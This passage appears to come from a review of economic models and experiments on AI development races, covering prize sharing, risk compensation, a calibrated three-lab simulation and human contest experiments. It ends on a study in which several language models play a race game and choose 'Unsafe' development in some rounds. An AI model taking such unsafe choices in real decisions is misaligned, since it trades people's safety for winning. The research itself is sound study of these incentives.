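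The full model also gives numerical examples of how a safety improvement can backfire between less hostile states. In one, e is 0.3 and a version that a state understands well carries a 5% risk. If the most powerful version that a state can build carries a risk above about 20%, neither state deploys while one is behind. If they draw level, both deploy the version they understand well. Solving the model for these values gives a total risk of about 4%.

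Suppose a new technique cuts the risk of the most powerful versions from 25% to 15%. Both states deploy them immediately, and the total risk rises to about 16%. If it had cut the risk to 6%, the total would still be above 6%.

These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium. Stafford and colleagues also note that their results depend on the laggard being able to win outright from behind. If a large enough lead made the laggard give up, they would expect the most corner-cutting when the lead was close to that size.

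### Slowing down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a race with no finish line between two firms. Each can change its development speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum, and earns more as its own system improves and less as its rival's does. Whenever the more advanced system is above a safety threshold that rises over time, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, even if the leader has paused.

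Suppose a year of progress at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 16% and lowers its rival's by 6%, so both gain about 10% if both race. As in the earlier example, the safety threshold rises at half of full speed, and the yearly hazard is constant above the threshold. The firms' behaviour then depends on two limits.

- If both firms race for a year instead of keeping to the threshold, their profits end up about 5% higher. When the yearly hazard is below 5%, racing together is worth the danger, and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
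- If a firm's rival will race whatever it does, racing for a year raises the firm's own profits by about 8%. When the hazard is above 8%, a leader prefers to slow down for a while even against such a rival.

Between 5% and 8%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh find that with a constant hazard this range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed.

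Surprisingly, firms that mostly take business from each other can agree to avoid a race at lower levels of danger, because they have little to gain from racing together. If each firm's progress lowered its rival's profits by 12% instead of 6%, the firms would gain only 4% from a year of racing together, and the lower limit would fall from 5% to 2%. But the upper limit would still be 8%, so they could still end up racing.

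When one firm is ahead, pacing requires it to give up its lead. The follower develops at full speed until it catches up, which adds no danger because danger depends only on the more advanced system. The leader may wait for the follower at once or race on for a while, which keeps its lead the same but takes it further above the threshold. When the two are level and the threshold is close enough, they wait for safety research to raise it to their level, then advance together as it rises. If the threshold is too far below them, waiting would take too long, and they race on.

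Whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects the follower to do next. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down for a rival that never does the same earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing. Slowing down is worthwhile if the leader expects the rival to slow down too once it catches up.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far the firms can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new system stays hidden inside the firm for a fixed time before deployment. A firm that breaks a safe pace can race unseen during that time. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead, which it keeps because both now move at full speed.

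In the middle range of hazards, pacing survives only if the hidden period is short enough. If the firms in the example discount future profits by 15% a year, the longest hidden periods that still allow pacing are:

| Yearly hazard | Longest hidden period |
|---|---|
| 5.1% | 4 months |
| 5.5% | 1.8 years |
| 6% | 3.9 years |
| 7% | 10 years |

A few months of secrecy would therefore end restraint only when the hazard is close to the lower limit. Above the upper limit, pacing is possible however long progress stays hidden. These durations depend on invented profit rates. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain from letting outside evaluators follow their internal work, because a firm has less reason to cheat if its rival would respond at once.

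### When waiting does not make anyone safer

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, more danger makes restraint easier. By contrast, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, as noted earlier. Two players there decide when to deploy a system worth V at a cost of I. With probability π the system is safe, and the follower gets a share S of its value while the leader gets the rest. Otherwise each player loses D. A player would rather lead than follow if

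(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I > SπV − (1 − π)D.

The loss D is on both sides and cancels, so the players deploy as soon as V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). With I = 10 and π = 80%, this gives:

| Loss D | Follower's share S | Players deploy when V exceeds | Leader expects a gain when V exceeds | Both together gain when V exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |
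| 100 | 25% | 25 | 50 | 62.5 |
| 100 | 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

In the first row, a player whose system is worth 20 deploys it even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger one from following. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the range of values where this happens the suicide region. A larger catastrophe widens the region. A larger share for the follower moves the region to higher values and, if the share is large enough, closes it. With a catastrophic loss of 100, the region is as wide at a share of 25% as at zero, but it disappears at 40%. With a loss of 1,000, it disappears only when the share reaches almost 49%.

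The two papers disagree mainly because they assume different things about what happens when a player holds back. In the preemption model, the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system, so holding back does not make anyone safer. The paper defends this assumption on the grounds that the race is already under way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival can respond, and a leader that pauses keeps the danger from growing while the follower is behind.

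Suppose the preemption model is changed slightly so that when one player waits, there is a 50% chance that its rival waits too, in which case neither gains or loses anything. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the players then deploy when V exceeds 25 if the loss is 100, but only when V exceeds 137.5 if the loss is 1,000. The size of the catastrophe matters again because waiting might prevent it.

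The loss also no longer cancels out if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, but in this case a larger loss makes the player deploy earlier. Suppose the player thinks its own system has an 85% chance of a safe outcome and its rival's has an 80% chance. With a loss of 100 and no share for the follower, it deploys when V exceeds 5.9, compared with 11.8 if it thought both systems were equally safe. With a loss of 200, it deploys at any value of V.

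The papers agree more about openness. The preemption paper also predicts that reliable monitoring will calm a race while the rival is still far from success. But it warns that a laggard may rush out an unsafe system if it sees that its rival is about to finish, so it recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize. This laggard resembles the hostile but capable one in Stafford and colleagues' model.

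### Income before the finish

AI developers earn money from their current systems while they work towards something bigger. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes both rewards in a race between two teams, each of which must complete W steps. In each round, the teams divide some market income in proportion to their speed. The first to finish takes all of a large prize B, or the teams split it if they tie.

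A safe team pays for precautions in each round. An unsafe team skips them and works s times as fast, but a disaster may wipe out everything it has earned. It also earns nothing in any round in which observers catch it. Teams tend to copy strategies that have earned more, as in models of biological evolution, rather than calculate the best choice.

Take the values that Han and colleagues use in one simulation: a prize of 10,000, an income of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1, s = 1.5, a 50% chance of getting caught and a 75% risk of disaster. Using the payoff formulas in Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, a team's average earnings per round are:

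| Team and rival | 100 steps to the finish | A million steps to the finish |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 51 | 1.0 |
| Safe against unsafe | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe against safe | 38 | 0.3 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 19 | 0.4 |

When the finish is distant, the prize adds almost nothing per round, and teams do better by being safe whether their rival is safe or unsafe. A safe team does well against another safe team when the finish is near, but it almost always loses the prize to an unsafe one. In a population with equal numbers of both, unsafe teams then earn 28.5 on average and safe teams 26.4, so unsafe behaviour spreads. It reaches 81% of the population in the simulation by Han and colleagues, compared with 13% to 20% in their examples with a distant finish and the same risk of disaster.

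If the finish is so near that income along the way is negligible, everybody earns more when all teams are safe, provided the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, teams cut corners even though all of them would be better off if none did.

A shared final prize would narrow this range. If the loser received a quarter of the prize and kept it even if the winner's system failed, the upper limit would fall from 78% to 53% by the same calculation. An even split would lower it to 17%. Safe behaviour would then spread even at some risk levels where the teams would earn more by being unsafe.

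Han and colleagues also include teams that begin safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. These teams help sustain safety when the finish is distant, especially if unsafe work is hard to detect. When the finish is near, they cannot make up the time they lost by starting safely. Announcing that very powerful AI is about to arrive might therefore make developers less careful, whether or not it is true. A later experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), tests how players of a similar game behave when they fall behind.

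The model may overstate how attractive safety is, because it assumes that a disaster harms only the team that ignored precautions. If a disaster also harmed the rival, a safe team would lose part of its advantage. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that unsafe behaviour is much less common when a few developers have far more connections than the rest, since those few developers' choices influence many others.

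### What a short follower delay changes

A fast follower reduces the value of a lead, so a developer will accept less risk to gain one. But the developer can also try for new leads more often, so the total risk may hardly change. Suppose a lead earns a developer 10 a month until its rival catches up, and a disaster would cost the developer 1,000. It would accept a risk of up to 12% for a twelve-month lead, but only 3% for a three-month lead. If each lead lasts three months, the developer can try for a new one four times a year. Accepting a 3% risk each time adds up to a risk of about 11% over the year, close to the 12% it would accept for a single twelve-month lead.

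Fast following also keeps rivals close together, which is where, under the difference form, one more unit of performance most affects the chance of winning. Cabral and Anderson's condition for mutual risk-taking also applies when neither player is far ahead. In the mildly hostile example from Stafford and colleagues, suppose the laggard has a 75% chance of moving up a level each period, instead of 25%, until it catches up, and nobody changes their choices. The total risk then rises from about 4% to 6%, because the states are more likely to draw level and deploy before the technology is safe.

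But level rivals are not the most dangerous in every model. A very hostile follower with capable technology becomes more careful when it catches up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms begin to coordinate their pace only once they are level, and a leader gives up less by waiting for a follower three months behind than for one two years behind.

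## A calibrated simulation of the prize's effect

Most of the numbers in the models above are invented, so the models show the direction of a prize's effect on developers but not its size. Gan fits a model of three competing labs to a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for slowing AI development in the United States. The result is still a scenario rather than a forecast, but it can be used to compare the sizes of the effects.

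### Three labs and one catastrophe

The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. A lab that uses 50% for capability research completes the takeoff in 18 months, a pace Gan calls full speed.

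A lab that halves the share of its computing power used for research, to 25%, finishes in 22 months. It would take 36 months if halving the share doubled the time. The delay is smaller because the lab's computing power doubles every six months, and because quadrupling the amount used for research only doubles the pace of progress.

Each month that a system of a given capability is in use adds danger, and so does each increase in capability. Safety research reduces both. A year of research at the 5% share cuts all later danger to 36% of what it would have been. Delay therefore gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also adds months of exposure.

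Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so the full-speed H of 1.39 gives a 75% risk. As before, each lab has a stake of 1 and the winner gets a further 3, but they lose all of it if any lab causes a catastrophe.

### When a lab accepts one more month

Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if every lab takes a month longer. At full speed V is about 8.3%, so if all three labs took a month longer, the chance of survival would rise from 25% to about 27%.

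A single lab weighs a month's delay differently. Suppose the three are level, with a decisiveness k of 0.075 per month.

1. The lab's own system causes a third of the danger, so its delay reduces cumulative hazard by only V/3.
2. Finishing a month later lowers its chance of winning by k × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points. With an extra reward of 3 at stake, this costs the lab 0.05, which is 2.5% of the 2 it expects to earn.
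3. Receiving everything a month later costs another 0.25%, the monthly discount rate.

The lab accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that V must be at least 8.25%. For N labs, a discount rate r and a prize spread p (Gan's "prize share"), racing labs settle where

V = Nr + k(N − 1)p.

Of the 8.25%, 0.25% comes from discounting, 0.50% from each lab ignoring the two thirds of the benefit that go to its rivals, and 7.5% from the contest.

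If the labs instead chose one research share together, delay would not change any lab's chance of winning, and they would count the whole reduction in hazard. They would accept another month of delay whenever V exceeded r, or 0.25%. Racing labs therefore require a month of delay to improve safety 33 times as much as labs choosing together would.

An extra month is worth less as the labs slow down, because more safety knowledge has built up and less danger remains. Labs choosing together would cut research to 0.06% of their computing power and take 69 months, with a 6% risk. This common choice maximizes the labs' own earnings, not society's welfare. It also assumes computing power keeps doubling for almost six years.

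### Changing the prize

The table shows how decisiveness and the division of the reward affect the race. The required V follows from the formula, and the other results are Gan's.

| Contest | Winner and two losers receive, out of 100 | Required V, per month | Research share | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67, 17, 17 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Half as decisive | 67, 17, 17 | 4.5% | 8% | 29 | 49% |
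| Spread of 0.25 | 50, 25, 25 | 4.5% | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Twice as decisive | 67, 17, 17 | 15.8% | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Spread of 0.75 | 83, 8, 8 | 12.0% | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Speed does not affect who wins | 67, 17, 17 | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |

Halving the spread lowers the risk by 26 percentage points, while raising the spread by half adds only 6. Labs that want to go faster than the baseline soon run out of computing power to move into research, because 5% of it always goes to safety.

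Sharing the prize more evenly reduces the risk nearly as much as a binding rule that could delay the labs by at most a year. The best such rule sets research at 7.7% and leaves a 47% risk, compared with 49% when the winner gets 50 and the others get 25 each. One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less. If it adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%.

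Adding labs intensifies the race even when it narrows the spread. If the business value and extra reward per winner stay the same, going from two labs to four lowers the spread from 0.6 to 0.43. But each lab then has three rivals to take the prize from, and the required V rises from 5.0% to 10.6%. Research rises from 11% to the 95% limit, and the risk rises from 53% to 81%.

### Why the race reveals only a product

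Nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth in this contest. Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50% on research and works backwards. At that share V is 8.25%. Subtracting 0.75% for discounting and the ignored hazard, and dividing by the two rivals, gives 3.75% for the product of k and p. Many combinations fit:

| Prize spread | Decisiveness needed | A one-year lead multiplies the odds against a rival by |
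|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.0375 | 1.6 |

Gan assumes the second row. Finding out how concentrated the reward actually is would require other evidence, such as the revenues of labs that fell behind.

The way labs react when a rival slows down slightly would be one clue to the size of the spread. The slowdown raises the other labs' chances of winning. If the spread is above 0.5, they slow down too, because they now have more to lose in a catastrophe. If it is below 0.5, they speed up, because each is now closer to an even chance of winning, where an extra month matters most. At exactly 0.5, the two effects cancel for small changes.

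### How much of a safety gain the labs give back

Suppose safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the labs stayed at 50% research, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But with less danger left to remove, another month of delay reduces the risk less, so the labs raise research to 61% and the risk falls only to 66%. The offset is 26%. It is 34% for a 50% improvement and 29% for a doubling. The offset is lower for the doubling because the labs reach the 95% limit and can't speed up any further.

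Gan reports these offsets only for the baseline contest. Solving the model's equations for the same 25% improvement under other prizes gives a wide range:

| Contest | Risk before | Risk after, if research did not change | Risk after | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of 0.75 | 81.4% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Spread of 0.5 (baseline) | 75.0% | 63.0% | 66.1% | 26% |
| Spread of 0.25 | 48.7% | 32.6% | 42.2% | 60% |
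| Speed does not affect who wins | 11.8% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 68% |
| Labs choose together | 5.8% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 65% |

The offset shrinks as the prize becomes more concentrated, as it did in the two-developer game above, but this simulation uses a fitted contest and three labs. Safety also improves more in absolute terms in the dangerous contests, by about 9 percentage points in the top two rows compared with 2 or less in the bottom two. The dangerous contests are still far more dangerous after the improvement than the others were before it.

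Slow-moving labs respond so strongly because their restraint depends on whether safety research makes waiting worthwhile. Gan calculates that a 10% rise in the productivity of safety research lowers the value of a month by 33% at the research share that labs would choose together, but by only 2% at the racing share. With the 25% improvement, labs choosing together nearly quadruple their research, from 0.06% to 0.22%, while racing labs raise theirs by about a fifth. If a rule raises the safety share from 5% to 10%, labs in a contest that ignores speed increase their research from 0.33% to 0.81%, and racing labs go from 50% to 59%.

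Better safety research can also slow the race. If it were a quarter less productive than in the baseline, waiting would achieve so little that the labs would put 95% into research, with an 89% risk. Raising productivity to the baseline would lower the risk to 81% if the labs kept research at 95%. But it also makes waiting more worthwhile, so they cut research to 50% and the risk falls to 75%. The labs' response adds to the safety gain, so the offset is negative, at about −80%. In this model, risk compensation begins only once safety research works well enough to have removed much of the danger.

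Requiring more safety work has much the same effect as making it more productive. The 25% safety share mentioned earlier lowers the risk only to 54% because the labs put the remaining 75% into research. If they had kept research at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 46%, so the extra research again offsets roughly a quarter of the reduction. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can reduce risk only through safety effort, and the labs have as much reason to race as before.

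A regulator that also fixed research shares could avoid the offset. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a case in which the extra computing for safety comes from computing that would have served customers. It is concentrated early in the takeoff period, when most of the danger is still to come. The risk falls from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. But this version has a single regulated lab whose research share doesn't change in response to the added safety, and racing labs would use part of the gain to speed up.

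### If every finding were public

Gan finds one arrangement that slows the labs without limiting their research, which is for every lab to publish each capability finding immediately. All the labs then work from the same findings, so a lab that does more research brings forward its rivals' finishing dates as much as its own, and its chance of winning stays at one third.

Publication also makes each lab account for the full danger. In the separate race, a lab gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier but counts only a third of the hazard it adds. With a shared frontier, each lab's research contributes a third of the change in both the common finishing date and the common hazard. The thirds cancel, so the labs stop where V equals r, as they would if they chose together. The risk is 6%, compared with 12% when the contest is removed but the frontiers stay separate.

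AI Futures Project proposes a similar incentive for a narrower purpose. Companies would spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish the code and results. A company that secretly used this computing power to improve capabilities would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors, so an auditor would not have to decide what counts as safety research.

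Actual publication is slower and less complete, and the delay gives the publishing lab a head start. At the fitted decisiveness, a lead of three months over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 39%. When a lab keeps research to itself, it again has a private reason to hurry. Bostrom adds in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that an originator can profit even from a freely published idea, because rivals need time to copy it and because the originator may own something that the idea makes more valuable, such as a larger stock of chips than its rivals have.

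Bostrom expects openness to make the race more dangerous. If everybody has the same algorithms, more developers stay close to the frontier, and a leader that pauses for six months to finish its safety work loses its lead. In Gan's ideal case there is no lead to lose, so a lab that does less research keeps the same chance of winning. The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Bostrom's applies when published findings let rivals catch up but being first still brings some advantage. Partial openness could be worse than either secrecy or full publication, since rivals would be closer together and still competing to be first.

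Publication also helps competitors abroad, which the model of three labs leaves out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower country that advances through its own research and through what it picks up from the leader. The follower picks up less as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress draws on American models and algorithms. A leader that published every finding would lose that advantage.

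### How much the assumptions decide

The contest's large share of the required V, 7.5% out of 8.25%, follows almost entirely from the assumed racing speed. The fitting procedure assigns to the contest whatever discounting and the ignored hazard can't explain. The assumed speed is not implausible. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* collects estimates that about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing went to research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though this includes free users and internal use.

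But labs may spend heavily on research for reasons other than beating rivals. Better models bring in revenue, which the payoff omits. The omission matters most where the labs reach the 95% research limit, because they then serve no customers, and a real company would lose its income long before that.

The labs in the model also believe in the 75% risk and race anyway. If they thought full speed carried a 10% risk, a month of delay at 50% research would be worth only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% they require without any contest. They would then go at least that fast even if speed did not affect who won. Gan finds that the contest is needed to explain the assumed race only when the full-speed risk is above about 12%. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, though Gan expects a full-speed takeoff to be riskier than these general estimates.

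The share of the danger that the contest explains also depends on which of the two causes is removed first, the contest or the hazard that labs ignore. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the 6% that labs would choose together. If each lab first counts all the hazard its own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. Counting only a third of the hazard triples the weight of every gain from speed, including the gain from winning. The contest's share averages 65% over the two orders. When the full-speed risk is 25%, its share averages 44%, so the ignored hazard explains more than the contest does.

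The inputs come from a thought experiment by AI Futures Project, which offers its 18 months, three companies and 75% risk "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It also supposes that a system of outside risk assessments could lower the risk to 40%. Gan treats this drop as the result of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how productive safety research is, which determines the offsets. The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Extra exposure then cancels so much of the benefit of waiting that a lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to race at full speed.

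The model also fixes the labs' safety effort at 5%. Customers add nothing to a lab's payoff, so a lab that could choose its safety share would move all of its customer computing to safety. Because the share is fixed, the model can't show whether outside safety work would crowd out the labs' own.

A lab in the simulation also cannot change its research share along the way. At full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, at an average rate of about 35% a month. A real lab might race through the safer stages and slow down for those months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms observe each other and adjust, a high enough hazard rules out perpetual racing. Gan's baseline may therefore overstate how long labs would stay at full speed if they believed the danger was that large.

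## Experiments with people and AI agents

The labs in Gan's simulation adjust exactly to their payoffs. People in laboratory contests usually respond to the prize in the predicted direction, but more weakly, and they also compete for reasons the theory leaves out. Many of these experiments measure effort, which costs the participant money but endangers nobody, so a prize that makes people work harder does not necessarily make them more dangerous. Others measure how much risk people take with their own results. Participants choose between safety and speed only in the AI race experiments.

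### Effort under different prizes

Cason and colleagues tried out the three rules described at the start on 144 undergraduates at Purdue University. In each round, a computer paired the participants at random, and both chose an effort between 0 and 100 at a cost that grew with its square. The computer then multiplied each effort by a random number, either between 0.5 and 1.5 (less luck) or between 0 and 2 (more luck). Everyone played 20 rounds under each rule for a prize of 100. Average efforts were:

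| Rule | Less luck: predicted | Less luck: actual | More luck: predicted | More luck: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer takes everything | 70.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Lottery weighted by performance | 34.6 | 51.3 | 31.1 | 46.1 |
| Division in proportion to performance | 34.6 | 45.2 | 31.1 | 42.4 |

Participants put in the most effort in a decisive winner-take-all contest, as predicted. But when luck played a small part, the difference in effort between that contest and proportional division was only about half the predicted size. More luck reduced effort under every rule, though only slightly when participants divided the prize.

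In theory the lottery and the division give the same incentive, but participants worked harder in the lottery. Risk aversion cannot explain this, because cautious participants held back more in the lottery than in the division. A wish to win may explain part of it. When Cason and colleagues held a contest with a prize of zero, almost 60% of participants still paid to compete. Those who paid more also tended to work harder in the contests for money, especially in the lottery, which, unlike the division, produces a winner. If the heads of AI companies also want to be first for its own sake, dividing the money would not remove that motive.

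*Essays on experimental investigation of lottery contests*, a Purdue dissertation, also found that unequal prizes drew more effort than equal ones, and that a single contest for one prize drew the most. But Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, found that proportional prizes attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement than winner-take-all prizes, because they discouraged weaker participants less and left the performance of stronger ones unchanged. This is an advantage unless the technology is dangerous, in which case it supports the concern that rewarding losers may draw more competitors into the race.

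### Gambling under different prizes

*Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016) measured effort and gambling separately. In Copenhagen, 237 participants competed in groups of three for a total of 360 Danish crowns, then about $61. Each participant's result was their chosen effort plus a random number between −50 and 50. For a fee, participants could widen this range by up to 30 in each direction, which made very good and very bad results more likely without improving the average. The instructions compared effort to pushing an old cannon forward, and widening the range to fitting a longer barrel that sends some shots further and makes others fall short.

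| Split among first, second and third (%) | Effort: predicted | Effort: actual | Widening of the range: predicted | Widening: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 58, 33, 8 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 42, 33, 25 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

Participants gambled significantly more (in the statistical sense) when the winner took everything than under any of the three shared prizes, but they worked no harder than under two of those three. A wider range of outcomes raises the chance of finishing first and the chance of finishing last, and finishing last is financially worse than finishing second only if second place pays more.

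The prize had only a small effect, however. Under winner-take-all, the random part of the result ran on average from −55.5 to 55.5, a range only 3% wider than under the 50, 50, 0 split. Some of the gambling looks like error. Participants who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning gambled less under the shared prizes, where gambling was not worthwhile, and participants generally gambled less as they gained experience. Those who worked hardest also tended to gamble the most, so an organiser who excluded the gamblers might lose the best performers.

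People also gamble in contests where gambling can only hurt them. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, gave 192 students in Stavanger 100 points in each of 15 rounds and let them bet any number of those points in a lottery with a 20% chance of winning. Whoever then had the most points in the group won a cash prize, and the others got nothing. The best strategy is to bet nothing, because a student who bets less than each of three rivals wins whenever all three lose, which happens 51% of the time.

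| Contest | Average bet | Bets of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Two contestants, no news of the winner's score | 17.8 | 63% |
| Four contestants, no news of the winner's score | 36.7 | 28% |
| Four contestants, who learn the winner's score | 50.5 | 20% |

A high winning score in one round led the other participants to bet more in the next. They saw the successful gambles but not the failed ones. Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that people may simply associate success with taking risks. The winner always took the whole prize, so the experiment shows the effects of more rivals and of visible winners, but not of sharing the prize.

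*Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2012) reports an experiment in which people competing in tournaments took more risk when they got evaluations of their investments more often. Studies without a tournament have tended to find the opposite.

In other experiments, participants have behaved more as theory predicts. In *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010), two people chose between a safe and a risky strategy. The best choice depended on the size of any lead and on whether the two risky strategies tended to succeed together, and most participants chose roughly in line with the model. Nieken's test of Hvide's prediction that contestants will gamble and make little effort had more mixed results. According to Andersson and colleagues, people who gambled did make less effort, but about half of the participants still had not chosen the more variable option after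 27 rounds.

### An AI race with a personal risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han summarise other contest experiments, including one by Spadoni and co-authors. In these experiments, people often took more risk when it improved their relative performance, when they had a low chance of winning, or when the contest was closer to winner-take-all. Fernández Domingos and Han's own experiment adds a choice between safe and unsafe development.

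Pairs of online participants acted as companies in a technology race. In each round, each participant chose Safe, which moved them forward by one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The participant who was ahead at the end received 100 points, worth £2, and in a tie each received 50.

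The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who had played Unsafe half the time under the 60% maximum therefore faced a 30% risk. The loser faced no such risk and kept the small payments from each round. Over nine rounds, the expected length, average earnings are:

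| Participant and rival | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe against always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe against always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At the two higher maximums, participants do much better if both are always safe. But against a rival who is always unsafe, playing safe earns slightly less than playing unsafe, even at 90%.

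Fernández Domingos and Han found that, from the second round on, participants played Unsafe 56% of the time, whether the maximum was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, they had expected people to play Safe more often at 90%. They had also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict their choices, but people who preferred riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

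### How much safety the participants gave back

Lowering the maximum risk works like a safety technology because it makes the same Unsafe choices less dangerous, so the offset can be estimated from the published averages. Under the 90% maximum, the average participant built up a setback risk of 50.8%, which applied if they won. With the same choices, a 60% maximum would have reduced this to 33.8%. The actual figure was 33.5%, so the offset was about −2%, or practically zero. Because of sampling error, the true offset could be roughly 20 percentage points higher or lower, and the range is somewhat wider because partners influenced each other.

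If all participants had played Unsafe in every round under the 60% maximum, the offset would have been about 155%, far more than the actual offset. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the experiment's evolutionary model, in which players copy strategies that earn more. At the model's main setting, the share of Unsafe choices jumps from 2% to 98% when the maximum falls from 90% to 60%, so the safer technology would have raised the setback risk from about 2% to 59%. Fernández Domingos and Han had to add much more random behaviour to the model to fit what people did.

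Real people may not make the abrupt switches seen in some models of risk compensation. This is not reassuring, because participants who did not become more reckless when the maximum risk was lower had also not been much more careful when it was higher. When the maximum was 90%, they ran a risk of about one half.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% maximum after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted. Unsafe play was higher in this group, at 64%, but this comparison is weaker because they recruited the group later and 69% of it came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the group with the 60% maximum. The difference is no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusts for participants' backgrounds and allows for partners influencing each other. It also implies an offset of only 3% when the maximum falls from 60% to 10%. The offset would have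 been only 16% even if participants had always played Unsafe.

The experiment cannot show whether the prize affects the offset, because every pair competed under the same prize rule. It also did not test a shared hazard, since a setback hurt only the winner and a participant could avoid it by losing.

### Copying the rival

When the data didn't support their main predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants followed their rivals. If a participant had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that the participant would play Unsafe next by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Participants who started with Unsafe also tended to play it more often later.

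The evidence that falling behind makes people unsafe is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. When both participants had just played Safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when first-round choices are excluded. After both had played Unsafe, the participant in front was, by the same estimates, if anything slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. In addition, playing Unsafe puts people in front, and winners had played it 16 percentage points more often than losers.

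None of these patterns proves that one choice caused the next, because each choice depends on everything that happened before it. Copying still matters for the offset, because if one developer uses a safety gain to move faster and the others follow, the total response could be larger than any of them would have chosen alone.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often, averaging 17%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it most often, averaging 83%. People averaged 56%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 22%, and its Claude Opus 5 averaged 33%.

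For five of the models, Pham and colleagues publish the share of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk. The last column gives the offset, calculated as before.

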